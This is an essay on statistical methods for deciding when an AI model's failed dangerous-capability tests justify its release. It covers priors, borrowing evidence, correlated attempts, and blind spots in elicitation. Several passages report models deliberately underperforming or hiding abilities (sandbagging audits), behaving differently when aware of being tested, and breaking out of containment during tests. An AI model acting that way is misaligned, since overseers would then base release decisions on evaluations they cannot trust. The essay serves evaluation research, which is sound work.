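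Mixtures are much better at correcting an alarming forecast than a reassuring one, because a run of failures strongly contradicts an expert who predicted many successes but can't contradict one who predicted failures. In the laboratory trial with novices, giving the forecast of 27% the weight of 100 participants would have turned an observed 5.2% into an estimate of 17.5%. An 80/20 mixture with a flat prior would have cut the forecast's weight to below 2% and given an estimate of 6.5%.

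### Making the discount depend on similarity

Other methods measure how similar the old and new results are. A commensurate prior centres the new success rate on the old one and estimates how far apart they are likely to be. On the log-odds scale, this is

log-odds(θ_new) ~ Normal(log-odds(θ_old), 1/τ)

The symbol ~ means "has the distribution", and 1/τ is the variance, so a large τ means heavy borrowing. If the old rate is 2.5%, the 95% interval for the new rate is 2.2% to 2.9% when τ = 200 and 0.4% to 15% when τ = 1. Chen and colleagues use the data to choose between a value near 200 and values below about 3. They warn that the size of τ is hard to interpret because it depends on how the analyst has set up the model. With only one old set of results, there is also just one comparison from which to estimate τ.

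An elastic prior uses a more direct rule. The analyst calculates a score T for how well the old and new results agree, and a function g turns the score into a discount between 0 and 1. One version for the running example would be

prior(θ) = Beta(1, 1 + 38 × g(T))

The FDA points out that this flexibility can make a particular function hard to justify. Suppose the developer gives the panel prior full weight unless that prior implied less than a 5% chance of at least as many successes as the test produced, in which case the developer drops it. With two successes in 20 attempts, the prior keeps its full weight and the probability that θ exceeds 5% is 43%. With a third success, the developer drops the prior and the probability jumps to 98%. A smoother function avoids the jump, but the developer still has to defend its shape.

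The Stopping Rule Principle doesn't cover an elastic prior, because the prior depends on the results it will help to analyse. The principle also doesn't cover the self-adapting mixture, which sets its weights by checking whether the old and new results differ by more than some important amount. Such methods can also fail at their main task, which is to borrow less from the old data when the new data conflict with them. *WOW* (2025), which proposes another way to choose the weights, gives an example in which adaptive methods still borrow too much.

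Hierarchical models treat several success rates as draws from a common distribution:

log-odds(θ_j) ~ Normal(μ, σ²) for each group j

The more similar the groups' results are, the smaller the estimate of σ and the more each group's estimate relies on the other groups' data. With only two or three groups, there is little evidence about σ, so the analyst's prior for σ largely determines how strong that reliance is.

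These statistical models also assume that the groups are exchangeable, meaning that nobody who saw the results without their labels could tell which group was which. That is often reasonable for similar tasks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lets results on Python programming inform the estimate for C++, but treats programming and law as unrelated. The assumption is less plausible for successive AI models, because anyone shown success rates of 1%, 4% and 15% would guess that the 15% belonged to the newest.

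### Choosing the least favourable prior

An analyst can use a set of priors instead of one and report the range of conclusions. Suppose the experts agree on the shape of the panel prior but think it should count as between 21 and 40 attempts. After 20 failures, the probability that θ exceeds 5% is then between 4.8% and 12.9%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues take a similar approach to the reliability of language models, using a set of priors at each level of their hierarchy.

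Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, distinguish two uses of such a set. A robust analysis measures how wide the range of conclusions is, because a narrow range means that disagreement about the prior doesn't matter. A conservative analysis checks whether the worst conclusion in the range is still acceptable. The worst conclusion matters more for a release decision, since even a narrow range can lie entirely above the permitted risk.

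One well-studied set, associated with the statistician James Berger, is the ε-contamination class. It contains every prior of the form

(1−ε) × panel prior + ε × h

where h can be any distribution at all. With ε = 20%, the developer doubts the panel exactly as much as in the 80/20 mixture. But now the analyst looks for the h that makes the model look most dangerous after a run of failures, and that h puts all its probability just above 5%. Any higher rate would make the failures less likely, so the results would count against it more quickly.

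After 20 failures, the probability that θ exceeds 5% can be as high as 16%, compared with 5.4% for the mixture. The model needs 51 failures for clearance instead of 22. The developer's doubt has the same total weight in both calculations, but the flat prior puts most of it on rates that a short test would detect, while the least favourable prior puts it on the rates that a short test is most likely to miss.

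### Conservative Bayesian inference

The contamination class still gives 80% of its weight to the full curve of the panel prior. Engineers who assess safety-critical software often can't justify that much detail. An expert may have good grounds for being 80% sure that a reactor's protection system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, but no grounds for preferring one curve to another below that rate. Conservative Bayesian inference keeps only the statements that the expert can defend and uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) started this line of work. Others have since applied the method to nuclear protection software and self-driving cars.

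#### Deriving the simplest result

Suppose the developer can defend only one statement, which is that it is q sure that θ is at most r, where r is below 5%. The model then fails n times in a row. By Bayes' rule, the probability that θ exceeds 5% is

P = A / (A + B)

Each success rate θ contributes its prior probability multiplied by (1−θ)^n, the chance of n failures at that rate. A is the total contribution of rates above 5%, and B is the total contribution of all other rates. The least favourable prior makes A as large as possible and B as small as possible.

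The remaining probability, 1−q, can lie anywhere above r. Any of it between r and 5% would add to B, so the least favourable prior puts all of it above 5%. Within that range, failures are most likely just above 5%, which gives

A = (1−q) × 0.95^n

The q that the developer trusts has to lie between 0 and r. Failures are least likely at r itself, so

B = q × (1−r)^n

The worst case is therefore a prior with only two possible success rates, r and a value just above 5%:

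P = (1−q) × 0.95^n / [(1−q) × 0.95^n + q × (1−r)^n]

This falls below 5% once

n > ln[19 × (1−q)/q] / ln[(1−r)/0.95]

The table shows how many straight failures the model needs for clearance.

| Developer's confidence q | That θ is at most 1% | That θ is at most 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72 | 114 |
| 80% | 38 | 60 |
| 90% | 19 | 29 |

The figures for 50% confidence match those for Wald's test with a 5% error rate, because both calculations compare two success rates that start out equally likely.

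*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses this result to calculate how far self-driving cars must travel without a fatality before anyone can be 95% confident that they are as safe as human drivers. A conventional calculation requires 275 million miles. If an assessor is already 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, the conservative method requires only 69 million miles. If the assessor is 10% sure, it requires 476 million.

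#### How much the shape of the curve contributes

The method also shows how much of the panel prior's reassurance comes from the choice of a Beta distribution. The panel prior implies a 32% probability that θ is at most 1%. If the experts could defend only that statement, the model would need 90 failures for clearance, compared with 20 under the panel prior and 58 under the flat prior. The experts may not have believed in the exact shape of the curve, since an analyst could have chosen it for convenience after hearing a best guess and a weight.

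The developer can shorten the test only by justifying each additional expert belief, such as a probability for each of several ranges. Salako and Muhammad show that as the stated beliefs become more detailed, the conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

It also matters which statement is taken from the panel prior. The prior also implies an 86.5% probability that θ is at most 5%, but that statement alone would never be enough to clear the model, even though it sounds more useful. The least favourable prior would put 86.5% of the probability at exactly 5% and the rest just above it, and those two rates are too close to distinguish with any number of attempts.

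#### What the method doesn't guard against

The method is conservative about anything the developer doesn't specify, but it takes the developer's statement as true. An overconfident developer who is 90% sure that θ is at most 1% can clear the model after 19 failures, one fewer than with the original panel prior. A model exactly at the threshold would pass that test 38% of the time.

Successes are harder to handle than failures, because if the trusted part of the prior could lie at zero, a single success would rule it out completely, and no later run of failures could clear the model. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by assuming that even the safest car has some minimum rate of fatal accidents. In the running example, suppose the developer is 80% sure that θ is at most 1%. A model that succeeds once then needs 110 attempts to be cleared if the assumed minimum is 0.1%, and 153 if it is 0.01%.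 The required number of attempts therefore depends on a minimum that would be very hard to estimate.

The least favourable prior also changes with the question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that reusing one question's least favourable prior to answer another gives answers that are too optimistic. For the developer who is 80% sure that θ is at most 1% and has seen 38 failures, the prior that gives the highest average success rate puts the remaining 20% of the probability at a θ of about 3.7%. If the developer reused that prior to calculate the probability that θ exceeds 5%, the answer would be zero.

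Records that leave out important details can mislead in the same direction. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can miss a danger or brake for no reason. If the records count errors without saying which kind occurred, an assessor who tries to use them cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Salako and Muhammad also note in their 2025 work that even small departures from the assumption of independent attempts can significantly change conservative results.

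### Borrowing results from an earlier model

A developer may be able to replace the panel's 38 imaginary failures with real ones from an earlier model. If that model failed all 38 of its attempts at the same task, and the developer counts them in full, the new model can be cleared after 20 failures of its own. A prior based on real failures is easier to defend than an expert's guess, because a reviewer can inspect the attempts. But counting them in full assumes that the new model is no better at the task than the old one, and companies usually build new models to improve on old ones.

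Drug researchers face a milder version of this problem. Chen and colleagues point out that matching old patients to new ones can't correct for doctors getting better at giving the standard treatment. Likewise, if a developer gives both models the same tasks, tools and computing budget, the main difference between them remains.

The discount in a power prior has a simple interpretation here. Suppose the new model succeeds g times as often as its predecessor, so the predecessor's success rate was θ/g. When success is rare, the chance that the predecessor failed n times is

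(1 − θ/g)^n ≈ (1 − θ)^(n/g)

If the new model's success rate is g times its predecessor's, each of the predecessor's failures counts as about 1/g of a failure by the new model. Suppose the rate has doubled to 5%. The predecessor then had a 38.2% chance of failing all 38 of its attempts, almost the same as the new model's 37.7% chance of failing 19 times in a row. A developer who sets a₀, the weight on the old failures, to 0.5 is therefore assuming that the success rate has doubled. If it has risen fourfold, the old failures count as about 9.5 attempts and the new model needs 48 failures of its own. If it has risen tenfold, they count as about four and the new model needs 54, so borrowing saves hardly any attempts.

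The FDA accepts a similar correction for a known bias between old and new trials if there is reliable evidence of the size of the bias, but that evidence is hard to get for AI models. A developer could compare the two models on easier versions of the task, where both sometimes succeed, but the ratio may be different on the hard version. A model that acquires one missing skill might go from almost never succeeding to succeeding half the time. Expert forecasts would be a poor substitute, because biosecurity experts badly misjudged the pace of progress on the virology test.

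#### A long line of models

Old results can add up over several generations of models. If two predecessors each failed 38 times and the developer counts all 76 failures in full, the probability that θ exceeds 5% is 1.9%. The new model would then qualify for clearance before anyone had tested it.

A power prior can give each earlier model its own discount. If the success rate doubles with each generation, the latest predecessor's 38 failures count as 19 attempts, the one before that contributes 9.5, and so on. The total never reaches 38, however many earlier models there are, so a new model always needs at least 20 failures of its own. The total is smaller if models improve faster. These discounts give a developer a reason to let old clearances expire and a rough guide to how quickly they should.

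#### When the new system is supposed to be safer

Engineers have studied borrowing most carefully for cases where the new system is probably safer than the old one. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider a protection system that replaces an older one, where the assessor is confident, but not certain, that the new system fails no more often. They prove that using the old system's distribution of failure rates as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even when the improvement is certain.

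An improvement can make a fault harder to find. Perhaps the old system had some chance of a high failure rate, which tests would soon have revealed. The new system may still have the fault, but with a failure rate just low enough to pass the tests. In one example, the old system's failure rate has a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution and the new system completes 10,000 demands without a failure. Using the old distribution as the prior gives an average failure rate of about 8 in 100,000, but the average could be as high as about 14 in 100,000 even if the new system is certain to be an improvement.

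*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the same approach to a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In the paper's example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios already completed, the winter results raise the assessor's confidence in the safety target from 84% to 90%. Further winter driving would add little, because it can't remove the assessor's remaining doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

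In tests of dangerous capabilities, developers usually expect a new model to succeed at least as often as its predecessor. If they can assume nothing more, the predecessor's failures don't support clearing the new model, because the least favourable prior can put the new model just above the threshold however incapable the old one was. The predecessor's successes still count against clearance, because if the old model was above the threshold, the new one should be too.

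The engineers' results apply more directly when a developer releases a smaller or cheaper model alongside a stronger one that it has already tested. The developer may then have good reason to believe that the smaller model is no more capable, especially if it consistently scores lower on benchmarks. Even then, the car example suggests that many failures by the stronger model may replace only a modest number of failures by the smaller one, unless the developer can justify being nearly certain that the smaller model has no unexpected strength at the task.

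## What failed attempts show when a test can miss the capability

The earlier calculations assume that a model that can do a task 5% of the time for an attacker will also do it 5% of the time in the test, which isn't guaranteed. As Barnett and Thiergart explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a success proves that the model has an ability, while a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find a way to bring it out. More attempts can compensate for weaknesses in a test that make success rarer. But if a weakness makes success impossible, no number of attempts will reveal that the model is dangerous.

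### How far scores rise with more effort

Capability elicitation is testers' effort to get a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning (extra training on the task). Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model. In one test, it exploited only 5% of a set of software memory flaws. When other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

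Recent measurements mostly concern the computing budget, which testers usually limit by capping the tokens a model can use in each attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* raised the cap on hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The most capable models could then reliably complete tasks that take a skilled person about 14 hours, up from about 2 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. The cap can also distort priors. Among models from the previous year, ability grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it with the larger budget, so a panel that extrapolated from tests with the smaller budget would have underestimated the next model.

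The effect varies a lot between subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than published tests normally allow.

| Benchmark | Usual cap (tokens) | Higher cap (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
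| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little, partly because their usual caps are already high. On HealthBench, the models' scores levelled off within a small budget. But on a set of short hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

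AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. With the smaller budget, the model would have a 36% chance of failing 20 attempts in a row, and a developer using the panel prior would then clear it. With the larger budget, that chance would be below 0.1%.

The developer could partly make up for the small budget with more attempts, but only if short attempts can succeed at all. Twenty-five short attempts use as many tokens as one long one and have a 72% chance of at least one success, compared with 30% for the long attempt. But about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million. A developer who capped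 that test at 10 million tokens could have run a thousand failed attempts without learning whether a longer one would succeed.

Attackers have little reason to stop at the testers' cap. An attempt with 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, so 58 of them would cost around $600. In AISI's separate experiments on simulated network attacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also recommended larger budgets for one of Anthropic's biology tests.

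Refusals can also hide an ability, and testing a version without safeguards doesn't entirely remove the problem. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 without safeguards still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though the company thinks the effect was too small to change its conclusions.

Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, or don't try their hardest, and either can make a test result a poor guide to what they would do elsewhere. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts from a behaviour audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but gave little indication of how it changed the results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen,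 2026) found that six models behaved less safely in OpenAI's tests than in comparable real use, so the error doesn't always make a model look safer, though the study measured behaviour rather than ability. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic examined 800 transcripts from dangerous-capability evaluations and found no sign of deliberate underperformance that would have affected the results.

### Attempts that fail together

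Suppose the developer builds six versions of the practice network, runs ten attempts on each, and all 60 fail. With the flat prior, 58 independent failures would be enough to clear the model. But these 60 are not independent, because a model that lacks a skill one version requires will probably fail all ten attempts on that version.

Statisticians describe this with a within-task correlation ρ (rho). It is 0 if attempts on the same task are independent and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With N attempts in total and m on each task, the number of independent attempts that would estimate the average success rate equally well is

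N / (1 + (m−1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the developer's 60 attempts carry the information of about 11 independent ones:

60 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 60/5.5 = 10.9

The formula describes how precisely the attempts estimate an average. The value of an unbroken run of failures also depends on how success rates vary between tasks. If they follow a Beta distribution with an average of 5% and the same correlation, the model would fail all 60 attempts 41% of the time, about as often as it would fail 17 independent ones. Clearance requires 20 independent failures even under the panel prior, so neither 11 nor 17 is enough.

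More attempts on the same six networks barely help. With 100 attempts on each, the 600 attempts would still be equivalent to only about 12 independent ones. Building more versions would help much more. At ten attempts per version, the developer would need 32 versions to reach the equivalent of 58 independent attempts.

The correlation between failures matters most when every attempt fails, but it is hard to estimate then because the results don't show which failures tend to occur together. The developer would have to estimate it from easier tasks or from other models that sometimes succeed, and assume that it is similar on the hard task.

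Repeated runs are standard in published tests. McFadyen and colleagues ran each model five times on each of 71 short hacking tasks, for a total of 355 runs per model. If the correlation were 0.5 there too, those runs would be equivalent to about 118 independent ones. In part of their analysis, they also counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two runs succeeded, which excludes flukes. That rule is sensible for comparing generations of models, but it would be a bad one for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a model with a 5% success rate on a task would meet it only 2.3% of the time.

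### When the task differs from the danger

Even a model that tries its best with a generous budget is attempting only a proxy, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that failure at a proxy is reassuring only if the real attack requires the ability to do the proxy. Suppose the practice network can be entered only through a flaw in its software, while a real intruder could trick an employee into giving up a password. A model that is poor at finding flaws but good at deception would fail every attempt and still be dangerous.

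Proxies can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, as when AI helped non-experts write virus protocols but had no significant effect in the laboratory trial. CSIS notes that a model can produce any amount of propaganda without having an audience that trusts it. The practice network may also lack the security staff who would notice a real intrusion. These errors lead to unnecessary safeguards rather than a false clearance, but a developer can't assume they cancel out the errors that make a model look safer than it is. CSIS adds that safe tests can't fully reproduce settings such as classified networks or advanced laboratories, and shouldn't try to after recent failures to contain models during tests. Some mismatch will therefore remain however much a developer spends.

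### A limit on what failures can show

In the running example, the panel prior gives a 13.5% chance that the model is over the threshold. Suppose that in a fifth of the cases where it is over the threshold, the test would never reveal it, because of a low cap, a missing tool or a badly chosen proxy. This fifth is the blind share, s. The test's sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, therefore can't exceed 80%.

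If p is the starting probability that the model is over the threshold, the probability after a run of failures is

P = [p×s + p×(1−s)×L] / [p×s + p×(1−s)×L + (1−p)×M]

L is the chance that a dangerous model fails every attempt when the test is able to reveal it, and M is the chance that a safe model does. More attempts push L towards zero, but they leave p×s unchanged. Since M can't be more than 1, P can never fall below

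p×s / (p×s + 1 − p) = 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.865) = 3.0%

In the same calculation for 1,000 models, the panel expects 135 to be over the threshold, and the test can never reveal 27 of those. Even if it catches the other 108 and every safe model passes, 27 of the 892 remaining models are dangerous.

The 3.0% figure is based on the assumption that safe models never succeed. The panel expects many of them to succeed occasionally, at rates below 5%, so in practice the probability that the model is over the threshold stays above 3.0%. The table shows this probability under each assumption.

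| Straight failures | No blind share | Blind share of 20%, safe models never succeed | Blind share of 20%, safe models succeed as the panel expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 5.7% | 7.7% |
| 40 | 1.7% | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| 58 | 0.7% | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 8.9% |
| 200 | Below 0.1% | 3.0% | 14.2% |

In the last column, the probability never falls below 5%, so the developer can never clear the model. The probability starts to rise after about 40 failures, and by 200 it is slightly higher than before the test. It rises because 200 attempts should have produced about five successes at the panel's average rate of 2.5%, so getting none suggests that something is wrong with the test.

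The last column also assumes that the test is blind only to dangerous models, but a broken tool would probably hide a safe model's occasional successes too. If the test is blind to a fifth of all models, the probability falls to a low of about 5.6% after roughly 50 failures, then rises back towards 13.5%, the panel's original estimate. It rises because further failures give the developer good reason to think that the test can't reveal anything.

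A better stopping rule doesn't solve this. The betting method limits false clearances to 5% even if the panel is wrong, but only for models whose ability can appear in the test. A model whose ability can't appear fails every attempt and is always cleared eventually. If that describes 20% of dangerous models, at least 20% of dangerous models would eventually be cleared. Giving the panel's opinion less weight doesn't help either, because the fault is in the test.

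The blind share also prevents more data from settling disagreements about the prior. Without it, 74 straight failures were enough to clear the model under the panel's prior, the flat prior and the outside reviewer's more pessimistic one. With a blind share of 20%, the probability can't fall below 3% for the panel, 38% for the reviewer (who started at 75%) or 79% for the flat prior (which started at 95%), however many attempts fail.

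A different test can lower the floor, which more attempts at the same test cannot do. If a second test also misses a fifth of dangerous models, independently of the first, both tests would miss only 4% of them. Starting from the panel's 13.5%, the floor then falls from 3.0% to 0.6%. If the second test misses half of what the first one misses, because the two share some tools, the floor is 1.5%. If it misses all the same models, the floor stays at 3.0%. A developer would therefore learn more from a test with new tools, a larger budget or another team than from another hundred attempts of the same kind.

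### Estimating the blind share

The 20% in the example is invented, and nobody has a reliable figure for a real test. A direct way to get one would be to give testers models known to have a hidden ability and count how many they miss. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment, in which a team tested five models, some of which other researchers had trained to hide an ability. The testers classified one of the five correctly in the first phase and two in the second, when they could use more techniques. Many of the mistakes were false alarms about harmless models, so these scores are not estimates of the blind share. The whole study, including a practice round, used ten models, which Taylor and colleagues say is too few to estimate a detection rate.

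A useful estimate would need many more models. Starting from a flat prior on the blind share, testers would have to find the hidden ability in 13 models out of 13 to be 95% sure that they miss fewer than a fifth. They would need 58 out of 58 to be as sure that they miss fewer than one in twenty. The arithmetic is the same as in the running example. These models are also artificial, and an ability that researchers have deliberately hidden may be easier or harder to find than one that testers miss because they never thought of the right tool.

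Later discoveries about released models provide more realistic evidence. If a developer kept a list of everything its tests had failed to find, it could check each year how many of those abilities users or researchers had since demonstrated. AISI has already done part of this by testing with larger token budgets. Models solved 8% of its hacking tasks only between 10 million and 50 million tokens, so a 10-million-token test would have missed those solutions. Because the 8% is a share of all the tasks, including some that no model solved, the smaller budget missed a higher share of the solvable ones. But a count of later discoveries will usually be too low, because people lose interest in old models and attackers don't publish what they find.

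Independent retesting gives another estimate of how much a test misses. Suppose two teams test the same model without seeing each other's work. The first team finds 12 abilities, the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The first team missed 2 of the second team's 10, which suggests that it misses about 20% of the model's abilities (its blind share). Ecologists use similar reasoning to estimate how many animals they have failed to count. The estimate is too low if the teams use the same tools or think alike, because they will miss the same abilities. CSIS recommends recurring independent tests, which would allow this comparison if the teams published their results separately.

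Developers can also check directly whether a test missed a capability because its budget was too small. AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget by raising the cap until a model stops solving new tasks. If the number of solved tasks is still rising when the test ends, as it was for all ten models on the short hacking tasks, the cap was too low to show the model's limit. A plateau is better evidence of the limit, but only for the tools and prompts that the testers used.

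### Stating the assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulators should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests, justify them, and let outside experts review the justifications. For an existing model, the main assumptions are that the testers have considered every relevant route to harm, that the proxy tasks are valid, and that capability elicitation was good enough. Barnett and Thiergart think that a developer who can't justify these assumptions should not use the tests to argue that the model is safe, and that regulators should be able to halt development.

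Some of this information would be easy to provide. AISI wants testers to report their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from a restrictive test. Without such details, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out, a claim about what a model can do is really about one test configuration. Outside graders already look for some of these details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers on whether they explain why their capability elicitation matches what attackers could manage. One framework received 75% because it linked its elicitation effort to attackers' resources and listed some techniques, but it didn't specify those resources or how much computing it would use for fine-tuning.

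Many of the assumptions can't be turned into numbers. Barnett and Thiergart say that there is no principled way to tell whether capability elicitation is complete, and that several of the assumptions can't be well justified at present. They are more hopeful about misuse, where testers only have to do better than attackers and may have advantages such as versions without safeguards. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the model's weights. For a model acting on its own, testers would need to get close to the limit of its abilities, and nobody knows how to show that they have. Taken strictly, the proposal could therefore stop development over a doubt that no test can currently remove. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, however, that gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't prove that a hidden dangerous ability exists.

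Leaving the blind share out of the calculation sets it at zero, which is harder to defend than a rough guess. The developer doesn't need an exact figure, because it can calculate how large the blind share would have to be to change the decision. If safe models succeed as often as the panel expects and the test is blind only to dangerous ones, a long enough run of failures can clear the model as long as the blind share is below about 14%. Experts who couldn't choose between 5% and 10% might still agree that it is below 14%. Under the reviewer's prior, the blind share would have to be below 2% even if safe models never succeeded. Hardly anyone could show that, since testers would have to uncover 148 out of 148 hidden abilities to be 95% sure.

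## Choosing between release, restriction, more testing and a pause

The 5% limit for clearing the model in the running example was arbitrary. A developer can set the limit more sensibly by comparing the harm each mistake would do. The same comparison helps the developer decide whether more testing is worthwhile and what a pause would have to achieve.

### When release is the better choice

Suppose releasing a dangerous model causes a loss L, withholding a safe one causes a loss c, and the right decision causes no loss. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected loss is p × L from releasing it and (1−p) × c from withholding it. Release is better when

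p < c / (c + L)

The limit is 1/20, or 5%, if L is 19 times c, and 1% if L is 99 times c. The table shows how many times in a row the model must fail to get below each limit.

| L compared with c | Release when p is below | Failures needed, panel prior | Failures needed, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 times | 5% | 20 | 58 |
| 99 times | 1% | 51 | 89 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 96 | 134 |
| 9,999 times | 0.01% | 141 | 179 |

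Each tenfold increase in the ratio adds about 45 failures, whichever prior the developer uses.

The result depends on whose losses count. If the true ratio is 99 to 1 but the developer counts only a tenth of the harm, because the rest falls on outsiders, it will release the model at any probability below 9.2%. With the panel prior, reaching that threshold takes 8 failures instead of 51.

The rule also treats every model above the threshold as equally harmful. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026), which is about whether to launch a new policy or roll it back, gives a more general formula that averages the loss over every possible effect size. Suppose the harm from releasing the model is proportional to θ and equals the loss from withholding it when θ is 5%. The developer should then release the model if the average estimate of θ is below 5%. The panel prior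 has an average of 2.5%, so it would allow release without any test, while the flat prior would require only 19 failures. The assumption about how harm grows with ability can therefore matter as much as the prior.

### Limited access as a middle option

Developers can also release a model only to some people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes limiting a model with dangerous capabilities to vetted users and approved uses. This reduces the opportunities for misuse, but it also reduces the benefits of a model that would have been safe to release widely.

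| | Loss if the model is safe | Loss if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| General release | 0 | 54c |
| Limited access | 0.44c | 10.8c |
| Withholding | c | 0 |

Here limited access prevents four fifths of the harm from a dangerous model and gives up 44% of the value of a safe one. It is better than withholding the model when p is below about 5%, and general release is better than both when p is below about 1%. If the developer could only withhold the model or release it generally, it would release it once p fell below 1.8%. Adding limited access lets some people use the model sooner, but the public has to wait for stronger evidence that it is safe.

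Developers can't limit access to a model once they publish its weights. The zero for withholding a dangerous model is optimistic, because an unreleased model can still cause harm. Someone could steal it, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during an internal test.

### What more testing is worth

The value of information is how much a result is expected to improve a decision. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces its formal study to the statistician David Blackwell's comparisons of experiments. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines this value as the reduction in expected loss when someone uses the result as well as possible. If a developer will release its model whatever the test shows, the test has no value for that decision.

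When L is 19 times c and p starts at the panel prior of 13.5%, the expected loss is 2.57c from release and 0.86c from withholding. Without more evidence, the developer should withhold the model.

Now suppose it can run 80 attempts before deciding. With no successes or one, p falls below 5% and the developer should release the model. With two or more, it should still withhold it. The test is therefore valuable only because of the results that would change the decision:

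| Successes in 80 | Chance of this result | p afterwards | Contribution to the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8% | 0.2% | 0.31c |
| 1 | 22.2% | 1.6% | 0.15c |
| 2 or more | 45.0% | Above 5% | 0 |

Switching to release would reduce the loss by (1−p) × c − p × L. The contribution is this reduction multiplied by the chance of the result. The total is 0.46c.

If withholding a safe model costs $10 million, those 80 attempts are worth $4.6 million. They would cost the developer about $800 at AISI's average of about $10 for a long hacking attempt. At the laboratory trial's average of $12,000 per participant, 80 observations would cost $960,000. That would still be worthwhile, but not if withholding the model cost only $1 million. Delaying the release while the tests run would add to the cost.

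The value doesn't rise steadily with the number of attempts:

| Attempts before deciding | Value |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02c |
| 40 | 0.32c |
| 80 | 0.46c |
| 200 | 0.63c |
| Enough to know for certain | 0.86c |

Twenty attempts would add almost nothing to the decision, because even if they all fail, p drops only to 4.8%, where release is barely better than withholding.

The original stopping rule is flawed because it ends testing as soon as p is below 5%, when the developer has the least reason to prefer one decision over the other. After 20 failures, another 60 attempts would be worth 0.61c, more than all 80 were worth at the start. The 5% limit shows which choice is better if the developer has to decide immediately, but it is a poor guide to whether to stop testing.

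A rule that takes this into account compares stopping with paying for another test. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns AI agents that rely on stored information, gives a formula of this kind. Adapted to the running example, it is

V = min{ p × L, (1−p) × c, cost of the next test + expected V after it }

V is the lowest expected loss the developer can achieve. The developer releases the model, withholds it or runs the next test, depending on which of the three terms is smallest. To calculate the last term, the developer works backwards from the end of the longest test it could run. A computer can do this easily when the test results are a simple count of successes.

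As a shortcut, the developer can stop testing once the next batch of attempts would cost more than the expected loss of the choice it would make without further testing. No amount of testing can be worth more than that loss, which is 0.92c after 20 failures, 0.19c after 51 and about 0.02c after 100.

### A complete staged design

A single design for the running example can combine these calculations with the earlier methods, though no developer is known to use it. Its limits are 5% for limited access and 1% for general release, as in the table that includes the middle option.

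1. Before testing begins, people outside the company fix the prior, the losses and the rules for scoring an attempt. In this version they accept the panel prior.
2. The developer runs 20 attempts. If all of them fail, p is 4.8% and vetted users get access.
3. It runs another 31 attempts. If these also fail, p is 0.99% and the model can go on general release.
4. If any attempt succeeds, the developer suspends whatever access it has granted, and specialists examine what the model did.
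5. If further attempts of the same kind can no longer change the decision, the developer switches to a different test.

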